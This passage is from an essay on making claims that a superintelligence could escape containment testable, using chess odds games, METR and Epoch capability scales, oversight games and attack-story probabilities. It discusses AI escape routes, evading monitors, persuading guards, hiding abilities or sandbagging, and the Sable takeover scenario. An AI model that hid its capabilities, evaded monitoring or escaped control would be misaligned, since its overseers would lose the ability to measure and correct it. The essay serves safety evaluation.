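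The best-known challenge is older than Naor's scheme. In 1977, the inventors of RSA published a coded message in *Scientific American*, along with the 129-digit number that protected it, now called RSA-129. They offered $100 to anyone who could read the message. One of them, Ron Rivest, is usually said to have estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994, *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, by Atkins, Graff and colleagues, described the computation that had revealed the message, which gave the paper its title. By 2015, a person could factor RSA-129 in about a day on rented computers for roughly $30.

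The estimate assumed the methods and machines of 1977. Mathematicians later found much better methods and have continued to improve on them. Schneier (2019), in *RSA-240 Factored*, reports that a larger number was factored and relays a journalist's observation that better algorithms contributed more to the increase in speed than faster computers did.

The engineer's colleague could reasonably cite RSA-129. Experts had thought that a message encrypted using this 129-digit number was safe for longer than the age of the universe, and people broke it within 17 years using methods that did not exist when the experts made their estimate. But someone who had said in 1977 that a sufficiently clever mathematician would factor the number would have said the same about a 1,000-digit number, and so would not have helped anyone decide how long a number to use. The challenge did help with that decision,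 because it showed that 129 digits were no longer enough.

The engineer could set a similar challenge by putting a secret word inside her box and offering a prize to any team whose AI system gets it out of the box. She could easily check an answer without judging how intelligent the system was. If nobody claimed the prize, she would have to be more careful about concluding that the box was secure. A spy agency that could factor RSA numbers would have had good reasons not to collect the $100, and an AI system that could get the word out of the box might also have reasons to hide that ability.

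## Would naming the level of capability make the objection testable?

When the engineer asks how intelligent a system has to be to get out of her box, her colleague could answer with a number. He would then be making a capability-indexed prediction, a prediction that a named safety measure will fail against systems that score above a stated level on a test of ability. The test has to measure something other than escape, such as programming or mathematics.

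### What the prediction has to state

If he specifies only a score, he can still explain away a result. If the system did not get out during the test, he could say that it needed more time, or that he had meant only that it might get out. The table shows what he could write down to prevent this. The figures are only examples.

| Part of the prediction | What the colleague writes | What he can't say afterwards |
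|---|---|---|
| Measure | The sealed computer, with one text channel and one person reading it | "That isn't the box I meant" |
| Level | Any system that scores 170 or more on a published index, in its June edition | "It wasn't intelligent enough" |
| Time limit | Eight hours for each attempt, and all attempts before the end of the year | "It needed longer" |
| Attempts | 29, each with an instruction to get a secret word out | "You didn't try often enough" |
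| Failure rate | The word gets out in at least 10 per cent of attempts | "I only said it could happen" |
| Forfeit | He stops advising her employer to cancel the project because the box won't hold such systems | "My advice stands anyway" |

The forfeit is easy to leave out, but without it the colleague can be wrong about the box and still recommend cancellation as firmly as before. After the forfeit, he may still think that a system scoring 250 would get out, but he can't use that as a reason to keep a system scoring 170 out of the box.

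The number of attempts needed depends on the predicted failure rate. If the box fails with probability *p* in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it holds *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 10 per cent, the chance of 28 clean attempts in a row is about 0.052, and the chance of 29 is 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. Statisticians commonly treat a result with a chance below 5 per cent as too unlikely to attribute to luck, so 29 clean attempts would count as evidence against his prediction. A higher failure rate would make this run even less likely, so the same calculation covers "at least 10 per cent".

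He might still be right, because if the true rate were exactly 10 per cent, about one such test in 21 would end with no escapes. If the word gets out once, the engineer would need 46 attempts in total, with no second escape, for the evidence against the claim to be about as strong.

Lower failure rates take far more work to test. Five clean attempts cast serious doubt on a claimed rate of 50 per cent, but a claim of 1 per cent needs 299 and one of 0.1 per cent needs 2,995. On a related problem, METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that measuring whether a system succeeds 99 per cent of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. Diversity matters for the engineer too, because repeated attempts by one system may all use the same route.

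She should write down a prediction of her own. Suppose she says that the word will get out in no more than 1 per cent of attempts. One escape in 29 attempts wouldn't refute her, because the chance of at least one is about 25 per cent even if she is right. Two escapes would be hard to reconcile with her prediction, since the chance of two or more is only about 3 per cent.

### Chess with a missing piece

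Chess players have long run this kind of test. A stronger player can give odds, which means starting the game without one of their own pieces. The missing piece acts as a safety measure, and the players find out how much stronger someone has to be to win anyway. Anyone can also play chess against an opponent far above the human level, and AI researchers have no equivalent.

The Elo system gives every player a rating. If one player is *D* points ahead of another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is:

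*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A lead of 400 Elo points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. A lead of 200 gives 0.76, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The best chess programs are so far ahead of the best humans that we learn almost nothing from ordinary games between them, but either side can still win when the program starts with a handicap.

Grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs versions of the chess program Leela Chess Zero that give odds to anyone on Lichess. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) gives the result of a match with grandmaster Awonder Liang and announces one with Benjamin, which Blass (2025) followed on a chess forum in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*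 (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) report the largest tests.

| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time for each player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Nakamura | A few minutes | Won 14–2 |
| A knight | Liang | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 6 wins, 7 draws, 1 loss |
| A knight | Benjamin | Classical (slow) | Behind 3–4 with one game left |
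| A rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, rated 1900 to 2463 | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A queen, for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |
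| A queen | Nakamura | Bullet (about a minute) | Drew |

The Jerusalem games are the most surprising, because players had assumed for decades that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer in a slow game. The organisers paid prize money for wins and draws so that the humans would play seriously, and most of them moved pieces on a real board while Leela replied at blitz speed. Leela scored 22 points out of 31. By Elo's formula, that score implies a lead of 400 × log₁₀(22/9), or about 155 rating points. The opponents' average rating was 2166, so without its rook Leela played like someone rated 2321, roughly the strength of a FIDE Master, a title two ranks below grandmaster.

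In chess, then, it is false that a sufficiently superior player gets around any handicap that humans can set. Leela Chess Zero estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2400 would need an extra rook for an even match, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would need an extra knight. Benjamin, a grandmaster playing slow games, could no longer lose his eight-game match after the seventh game. But people had badly underestimated how large the handicap needed to be, as the engineer's colleague would have predicted.

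The results depend heavily on how long the players have to think. With a missing rook, Leela performed about 600 points better in blitz than in slow chess. In the $300 challenge, Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, when most players had three minutes each and no extra time per move. Kaufman then allowed them an extra second a move, and Xiong won the prize several days later. Any claim about the level of play at which a rook stops being enough must therefore include the time allowed. The engineer's eight hours and the fifteen minutes in a safe's rating matter for the same reason.

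These results also depend on what counts as holding. In Jerusalem the humans won only 5 of the 31 games at rook odds, but they avoided defeat in 13. If the engineer needs only to stop a system from winning, a draw is as good as a win. Leela lets opponents draw by repetition when it is still far behind, so a cautious human playing only for a draw might have done better than these results suggest.

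The humans usually lost because Leela kept the position complicated until they overlooked something, rather than because of one brilliant move. When the organisers checked the games with another chess program, they found that nobody had won with an accuracy score below 97 per cent, while some players had lost with scores of 90 to 92. A perfect defender with an extra rook would never lose, however strong the opponent. How well the handicap protects a player therefore depends on how often the player makes mistakes, and how well the engineer's text channel works as a safety measure probably depends on how often the person reading it does.

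Kaufman also made a prediction that comes close to the template. His next challenge removes Leela's two knights and gives each side three minutes. The prize goes to the first titled player who is ahead overall with at least ten wins. He expected that winning it would probably take someone rated over 2700, or someone of that strength at blitz, and added that he could be wrong. If a player rated 2400 wins the prize, his prediction is wrong, but he didn't say what he would withdraw in that case.

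### Two scales for AI systems

The engineer needs something that does for AI systems what Elo ratings do for chess players. Two scales are good candidates.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests (41 in June 2026) into one number. It uses many tests because the best systems eventually get nearly everything right on any single one, which then can't distinguish between them. Epoch estimates how hard each test is by comparing systems that have taken several of the same tests, and gives higher scores to systems that do well on the hard ones. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. A score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, and the scale has no maximum.

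METR's time horizon is easier to picture. METR first pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI system try the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which we can write as:

P(success on a task that takes a person time *t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The number *b* describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the system's 50 per cent time horizon. This is Elo's formula again, with tasks as the opponents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the system can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons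 of Frontier AI Models* notes that systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

Neither scale defines capability by whether a system can get around safety measures. A system with a ten-hour horizon could fail to escape the engineer's box, and one with a ten-minute horizon could persuade her to let it out. So if the colleague says that systems with a ten-hour horizon will escape, he is making an empirical claim.

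Both numbers are less precise than they look. In January 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the colleague had predicted that systems with a horizon of five hours would escape, he and the engineer could have disagreed about whether Claude Opus 4.5 qualified. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly change how fast they double.

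Equal steps on the scale may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that tasks got hardly any harder for AI systems between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. A colleague who expects the box to fail "two doublings from now" should therefore specify the starting horizon.

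The simplest way around these problems is for the two of them to agree that a system qualifies only if the lower end of its range is above the stated level. They should also name the edition of the index, because Epoch recalculates all its scores together when new results arrive, so a system's score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

### Guards that are weaker than their prisoners

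A score on either scale is useful to the engineer only if it helps to predict when her measure fails. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this for one kind of measure, in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one. They had language models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to defeat the supervision and a "Guard" tries to stop the Houdini. They paired every Guard with every Houdini and used the win rates to give each model two Elo ratings, one for each role. They then compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by whose answers people prefer.

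They expected skill at a particular game to depend on general ability *g* in three stages:

- below some level *g*₁, the model can't play the game, and its rating stays at a floor *E*₁;
- between *g*₁ and *g*₂, its rating is *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁), a straight line with slope α;
- above *g*₂, it already plays as well as anyone can, and its rating stays at a ceiling *E*₂.

They first checked this on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the total at 16 can always win, because the opponent can't reach 21 and can't avoid leaving it within reach. Leaving the total at 11, 6 or 1 works the same way. Models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings roughly followed the three stages, levelling off once a model had found this strategy.

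On these curves, a measure's failure threshold is the general rating at which the Houdini's curve is so far above the Guard's that the Guard loses more often than the engineer can accept. If the Houdini's curve reaches its ceiling before that happens, the measure has no failure threshold, and a more intelligent Houdini would do no better. The colleague is betting that the Houdini's curve for her box has no ceiling, or has one high enough to let a system out.

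Engels and colleagues then tried four games that resemble real supervision more closely. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a killer among the players. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a fault that another model has hidden in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, and a third model narrates what happens and decides whether the AI got out.

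| Game | As general ability rose, the Houdini's rating | The Guard's rating | Estimated success of supervision at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rose | Rose faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Stayed flat | Rose | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rose steeply | Rose only slightly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stayed mostly flat | Rose | 9.4% |

The percentages are estimates from the fitted lines, and they assume the supervisors get some help. Engels and colleagues assumed a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and they chose the number of links that worked best. A judge in Debate would be right half the time by tossing a coin, so the figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks beside the others. The estimates mostly fall further when the gap exceeds 400 points.

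These results weaken the hope that a weak supervisor will be enough, but they don't fit the colleague's picture perfectly either. If greater intelligence always helped a system get around supervision, the Houdini's rating should have risen in all four games, but in two of them it hardly moved. It did rise in Backdoor Code, but only because abler models more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those from weaker models. In Wargames, the Guard did badly even though the Houdini gained little from being cleverer, so the rules must have favoured the Houdini from the start.

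All of this evidence comes from models available by early 2025, playing roles that the researchers had assigned them. Describing an escape to a narrator is much easier than carrying one out. Still, the colleague needs this kind of evidence. If he claims that a supervisor 400 points behind will miss nine backdoors in ten, someone can test the claim by running a few dozen games between two current models with that gap.

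### When the scale runs out

In May 2026, METR added a warning to its published results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) took a person eight hours or longer, so a system that completed nearly all the tasks could have had a horizon of 20 hours or of 2,000. METR had already called the set "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Human times for long tasks are also uncertain, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this could lower the best systems' horizons by about 30 per cent, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

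The colleague's claim is about systems far better than any human, but the scale stops being useful at about the level where he would want to start using it.

But his prediction is about systems *at or above* a stated level, so he and the engineer need only a lower limit. Unreliable scores at the top of the scale are a problem only for predictions set near the top. If a system scores 16 hours and that is too high by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, its horizon is still about seven hours, and it is a fair test of any prediction set at five hours.

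METR has also made the scale longer. In November 2026 it published results on tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff had to judge some of the new work themselves. They asked AI systems to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful. Human judges can mark work worse than their own with some confidence, but they may not recognise work that is much better, so this way of extending the scale probably can't go on indefinitely.

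Chess has a better solution, which is to have programs play each other, so that nobody has to judge whether one program's move is more profound than another's. Ratings based on contests can keep rising long after humans have stopped winning. Engineers could rate AI systems the same way, for instance by having them attack and defend computer networks, as long as the rules leave no doubt about who won.

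### The wrong kind of ability

A high general score may say little about whether a system can get out of a particular box. Chess illustrates the problem, even though it is a single game with a single rating. In 2020 the program Komodo was already far stronger than any human, but it lost five games of a six-game match against the grandmaster David Smerdon when it started each game without a knight. A few years later the program Leela was beating stronger grandmasters at the same odds.

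The difference had little to do with ordinary chess strength. Several people working independently of the main Leela project had trained versions of the program especially for games at odds. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in such games, creating and sustaining tension, sometimes by giving away still more material, matters much more than playing the best moves. A commenter in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* says that the program chooses the "trickiest" move over the strongest, and that this would probably work less well against another computer. Anyone who had judged the safety of knight odds by Komodo's rating would have missed the threat from a program with a different skill.

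AI systems are more uneven than chess programs. METR found that time horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, notes that most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and little better than chance on hard science questions, while many AI systems do the reverse, so no single number can rank people and systems correctly on both. With four separate scores, the best systems in the summer of 2026 ranked above every group of humans on scientific knowledge but below human experts on abstract puzzles, though four of the ten runs of the calculation placed some of the human groups differently. The engineer therefore can't tell from a system's general score whether it is a superintelligence, which by definition far exceeds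 the best humans in nearly everything.

Success on tests may not carry over to ordinary work, either. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that systems can complete. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of task systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would suggest. If Naam is right, a system could reach the colleague's stated level without having the abilities the colleague had in mind. If the box held that system, the colleague could fairly object that it lacked those abilities.

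It is best to choose a scale that suits the expected escape route. If the colleague expects the system to break out through a software flaw, he can use a scale that measures the ability to break into software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes one, a version of the Epoch index built from about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a system can turn a known weakness into a working attack. If he expects the system to persuade the guard, he needs a scale for persuasion.

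A narrower scale would measure skills closer to the ability to escape. But if the engineer measured the system's skill only by its success against her own box, the claim would again be true by definition. The tests have to use other people's software and guards. The system's record in those tests would be a reasonable guide to its chances against her box, though success in them wouldn't guarantee that it would escape.

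### Curves that bend

All measurements so far are of systems that are, at least in most respects, less capable than those the objection is about. A trend line that fits these systems well may be wrong for more capable ones.

METR's trend has changed within a few years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though it noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. By November 2026, Newsroom America reported a doubling time of four months. Over two years, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 11 and the second by 64.

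The flat lines in Engels and colleagues' games may be fragile in the same way. They asked the narrator in Wargames to classify the strategies each Houdini had used, and found that all the models used much the same ones. They suggest this may be why the stronger models won no more often. A model that thought of a new strategy could start winning at once, and nobody could have predicted it from the earlier games. This is the colleague's best argument. Something similar happened with the Vigenère cipher, which nobody could break until somebody had a new idea.

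The engineer can't rule this out by testing weaker systems, but she can limit how much depends on it. If her box has held systems scoring up to 160, she might trust it with one at 163 but not with one at 190. She would test it again each time someone builds a more capable system, so that she never extrapolates far beyond her results. This approach is less useful if capabilities rise in large jumps, or if a system deliberately scores below its real level.

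She can also look for reasons why the curve should stay flat. The counting game has a ceiling because a player who knows the trick can't lose, and she can establish this without testing cleverer players. Physics may provide a similar ceiling for the walls of her box. She has no such argument about the person reading the text, so there she has to rely on the curve alone.

The colleague, too, should be specific about any bend he expects, saying roughly where it will come and what will cause it, such as systems beginning to model individual guards well enough to predict their replies. If he won't say where the bend will come, he can explain any set of results.

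### Levels that nobody has reached

The colleague can still avoid all of this by naming a level that is out of reach. He might say that only systems scoring 250 will get out, and that he predicts nothing about systems that score lower.

He is entitled to do so. A prediction about a system that doesn't exist yet can become testable later, and if 250 is his honest estimate, he shouldn't lower it to suit the engineer. But if he has no prediction about systems at 170, the objection gives him no reason to oppose using the box for one. His advice to cancel this year's project would then need some other support, perhaps the fear that the engineer's employer will go on using the same box when systems reach 250. The employer could address that fear by agreeing in writing to stop relying on the box at, say, 200.

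The engineer can also ask him for a failure rate at several levels. Suppose he answers 2 per cent at 170, 30 per cent at 210 and 95 per cent at 250. She can start testing the lowest figure as soon as she has a system at that level, although she would need 149 attempts without a failure to cast serious doubt on it. If he is badly wrong at 170 and then at 180, she has good reason to trust his figure for 250 less, even before anyone can test it.

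He could instead state his prediction in terms of the gap in capability between a system and its guards. He worries that a superintelligence would be far more capable than the people guarding it, and researchers can already put a weak guard in charge of a much stronger system, as Engels and colleagues did. A gap of 400 points between two present-day models may not have the same effect as a 400-point gap between a person and a superintelligence. But if the stronger model kept failing to get past the weaker one, he would have to explain why the same gap should matter so much more at higher levels of capability.

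## Would committing to a concrete attack story make it testable?

The engineer's colleague may be able to say how a system would get out of her box even if he can't say how high it must score to do so. She could ask him for an attack story, a step-by-step account of how a system would defeat her measure, written down before the test. He might write that the system will learn what the reader cares about from her replies, use this to win her trust, and persuade her to copy a file onto a networked computer. The engineer can check each step, and if the reader never copies the file, the story is wrong.

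Objectors rarely agree to this. They reply that they can predict the result of a contest with a superintelligence but not its moves.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write about a human with artificially increased intelligence. His editor's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* calls this problem Vingean unpredictability, after Vinge, and explains it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up knowing its moves in advance. They still knew that it would try to win, and they could predict the result of a game better than they could predict any single move.

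In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) offers a short proof that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could predict them, he argues, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

This is a good reason not to expect an exact forecast, but an attack story doesn't have to be one. The engineer wants to hear one escape route that would work, though the system may well choose a better one. A spectator at a chess game can see that a player who has left his queen undefended is going to lose. If his grandmaster opponent ignores the queen and wins faster another way, the spectator was still right. Similarly, if the colleague describes a route that works, he has refuted the engineer's claim that her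 box is enough, even if a superintelligence would have taken a different route.

If his route fails, though, a superintelligence might still find one that he missed. A failed story refutes only itself.

Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, but this doesn't follow from his proof. We can predict that Deep Blue won't move a bishop like a knight even though we can't predict its next move. Similarly, the engineer can trust the walls of her box without predicting what the system will do, as long as she knows that nothing it can do will get a signal through them.

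### RandomBlue

Arbital adds a thought experiment in which you play chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, write down how likely you think each legal move is. RandomBlue is an imaginary player that picks its moves at random, using your probabilities. On every turn you are as unsure of RandomBlue's move as of Deep Blue's, but you expect very different results. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you assume it saw something you missed, and you expect to do worse than before. But if RandomBlue makes the same move, you assume it was a bad move picked by chance, and you expect to win sooner.

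So a player being hard to predict is no reason to expect it to win. RandomBlue is as hard to predict as Deep Blue, and it plays badly. People are confident in Deep Blue because they have learned from its games that it is good at chess.

Before there were many such games, even experts found it hard to predict the results. *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides, records that in 1968 the chess master David Levy bet John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, and others $1,000 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. He won, although the program he played in 1978 took a game from him. Computers beat their first grandmasters ten years later. A comment on Arbital's *Deep Blue* notes that Kasparov won his first match against the program, in 1996, by 4–2. He lost the 1997 rematch by 3.5–2.5. Deep Blue calculated much faster than a human, but anyone who argued in 1996 that it must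 therefore win would have been wrong by a year.

People can now safely predict the result of a chess game because they have records of a huge number of games, and Elo ratings based on them. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains the book's distinction between "hard calls", such as which moves a chess program will make, and "easy calls", such as whether it will beat you. It is also an easy call that an ice cube will melt in a cup of water, even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. But people find these calls easy because they have seen many ice cubes melt and many chess programs win.

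There is no record of superintelligences trying to get out of boxes, but the colleague can cite other records, such as skilled people opening locks and breaking ciphers, or chess programs winning without a knight. He then has to argue that the engineer's box is like those cases. The chess results at least suggest that the size of the handicap matters a great deal. Testing whether present-day systems can get out of real boxes would give closer evidence. Such tests would be useful in much the same way as the computer chess games of the 1970s and 1980s, which showed that the programs were catching up, though they didn't settle when a champion would lose.

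The people who bet against Levy committed to a result, an opponent and a date without having to name a move, and they lost their money. Given Vingean unpredictability, the colleague may not have to describe a route, but he still has to make the same kind of commitment.

### The tenth-century householder

A more serious obstacle to writing an attack story is what Arbital calls strong uncontainability, the idea that people might not recognise a superintelligence's solution even if they saw it in advance. In one version of the air-conditioner example, someone asks a tenth-century householder how people a thousand years later might cool their homes. He might suggest building somewhere colder, or running a stream through the living room. Even if he happened to draw an exact blueprint of an air conditioner, he wouldn't expect it to cool anything, because he doesn't know how pressure relates to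 temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

If the engineer and her colleague are in the householder's position, he can't write the story of an attack that would succeed, and she would probably dismiss it if she read it. So she shouldn't judge attack stories only by how convincing they sound.

But the example assumes that nobody switches the machine on. A householder standing in front of a working air conditioner would feel the cold air even if he didn't understand where it came from. Likewise, the engineer can test an attack story that seems absurd to her, if she can do so safely, and see whether anything gets out.

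The comparison between centuries is also weaker than it looks. According to a passage Yampolskiy quotes, the tenth century couldn't contain the twentieth, even though people in both were biologically human. This gives us reason to doubt that we know all the relevant laws of nature. But if people's brains were much the same in both centuries, the difference came from a thousand years of observation and experiment. A system may be far more intelligent than its guards, but it can't run a thousand years of experiments in a sealed box.

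### One story and ten stories

Suppose the colleague writes a story with six steps, and each step has a probability of 0.8 of working if the earlier ones have worked. The probability that the whole story works is:

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

Each step is likely, but the story will probably fail. The engineer may find this reassuring until her colleague says that he has ten such stories. If they are independent, the probability that at least one works is:

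1 − (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.95

Now suppose that all ten begin with the same step. For example, they might all require the system to learn something about the reader's character from her replies. If that step fails, all ten stories fail with it. The probability that at least one works is then the probability of the shared step, multiplied by the probability that at least one of the ten sets of five remaining steps works:

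0.8 × (1 − (1 − 0.8⁵)¹⁰) ≈ 0.78

The next table gives the probability that at least one story works after various test results.

| What the engineer finds | Ten independent stories | Ten stories that share their first step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| One story fails at a later step | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| The shared step works | – | 0.98 |
| The shared step fails | – | 0.00 |

If the stories are independent, refuting one barely matters, and the colleague is right to shrug. If they share a step, a single experiment on that step can move the figure from 0.78 to either 0.98 or zero. In the second row, a story's failure raises the figure from 0.78 to 0.97, because the story had to get past the shared step before failing at a later one, which makes the other nine more likely to work. The engineer should therefore record the step at which each story fails.

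These figures depend heavily on the 0.8. If each step has a probability of 0.7, ten independent stories give 0.71, and if each step has a probability of 0.5, they give only 0.15. People who argue from the number of possible routes tend to leave this out. In *For FAI*, an online debate about whether nanotechnology is a good example, one participant replies that nanotechnology is only one of a dozen technologies an AI could use, so the chance that at least one works is pretty high. That argument is sound if each technology has a decent chance by itself and they don't all depend on the same doubtful step.

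A fixed story also understates what an adaptable opponent can do. If the system has two independent ways to complete each step, each with a 0.8 probability of working, then each step succeeds with probability 0.96 and the whole six-step story with probability 0.96⁶, or about 0.78. The colleague can use this figure only if he also writes down the second way to complete each step.

### Games with a secret middle

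In Yudkowsky's AI-box games of 2002, he played an AI trying to talk its way out. The games came close to a proper commitment, because the players fixed the minimum time and the stake beforehand. Under the rules Yudkowsky wrote down afterwards, the gatekeeper also made the final decision in any dispute about them.

Some of the other rules favoured the AI's player. He decided the results of any test the gatekeeper ran within the fiction, so a gatekeeper who demanded a cure for cancer had to accept that he had received one. Other rules made it harder for the AI's player to win. The gatekeeper had to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so it did not count as a win if he merely accepted the plans for a machine that a real AI could obviously use to escape.

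A member of the mailing list objected that the person playing the AI could lie, even when promising to follow the rules. Yudkowsky (2002) answered that it was the gatekeeper who had to announce that he had let the AI out. This guards well against a false claim of victory, but it confirms only the result. Because the transcripts are secret, outsiders can't tell whether Yudkowsky's wins had a step in common, or whether a second gatekeeper would have stopped him.

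His only hint is in *shut up and do the impossible*, where he writes that he used no super-clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

### Molecular machines

In Yudkowsky's other well-known story, about engineered nanotechnology, a superintelligence designs molecule-sized machines that make whatever it needs without human help. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, in the online supplement to his book with Soares, makes the current case for this, mostly from biology. Living things already contain working machinery on this scale, and the supplement treats them as a guide to what more advanced technology could do. It also argues that an AI could think at least 10,000 times faster than a person, and that the need for physical experiments probably wouldn't slow it down much.

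Many readers have doubts about that last step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who read a draft of the book, writes in his blog post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a large part of him "screams out" that there must be practical bottlenecks the book doesn't fully account for. He still came away convinced that governments should be more cautious about AI, so his support for caution didn't depend on the story. A commenter on his post complained that every such scenario comes down to an AI that is indistinguishable from magic.

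Unlike the claim that an AI will think of something, a concrete story gives critics specifics to check, sometimes decades later. A commenter in *For FAI* was 27 when Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made nanotechnology famous. He complains that nobody now holds Drexler accountable for what Drexler wrote in the 1980s, including a speculation about people of the commenter's generation.

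The dispute over experiments also suggests a step that the attack stories share. Whichever technology the AI chooses, it has to design something new that works, without many rounds of trial and error that might give it away. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power couldn't work out that human bodies use DNA, because this depends on accidents of evolution that somebody has to observe. But where people already have very accurate theories, thought alone can achieve a lot. For example, mathematicians discovered public-key cryptography without a laboratory.

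Researchers can test this step with harmless problems. They could ask AI systems of increasing ability to design a material with some useful property, and count the rounds of laboratory work each needs to succeed. If more capable systems need far fewer rounds, the step becomes more plausible for every story that relies on it. If the number hardly falls, all those stories are seriously weakened, at least for systems in the range tested.

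### Sable

The second part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable hides its plans from Galvanic's monitoring, spreads copies of itself, gathers money and human helpers, and causes a pandemic that leaves people dependent on it. Eventually it becomes a superintelligence that no longer needs them.

In *Resources for Part II*, part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that this story "isn't a prediction". Each choice they made may seem plausible on its own, but after a few such choices any particular path becomes very unlikely. They think the outcome is more predictable than the path, because many paths lead to it. They chose the story partly for convenience. A list of short answers explains the setup as "plausible and easy to write", and *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*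 says that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario among the plausible ones. They take the ending more seriously. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* describes it as their best guess at what is physically possible. They think it is hard to predict the exact technologies, but easier to predict that a superintelligence would come close to the physical limits.

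So a critic who finds an impossible step in Sable's plan has refuted a path that the authors already considered unlikely. That seems fair to me as a description of a story, but one path can't show what many paths have in common, so the claim that they lead to the same outcome is left without much support. The authors say that a longer book would have explored several scenarios, which readers could have compared for shared steps.

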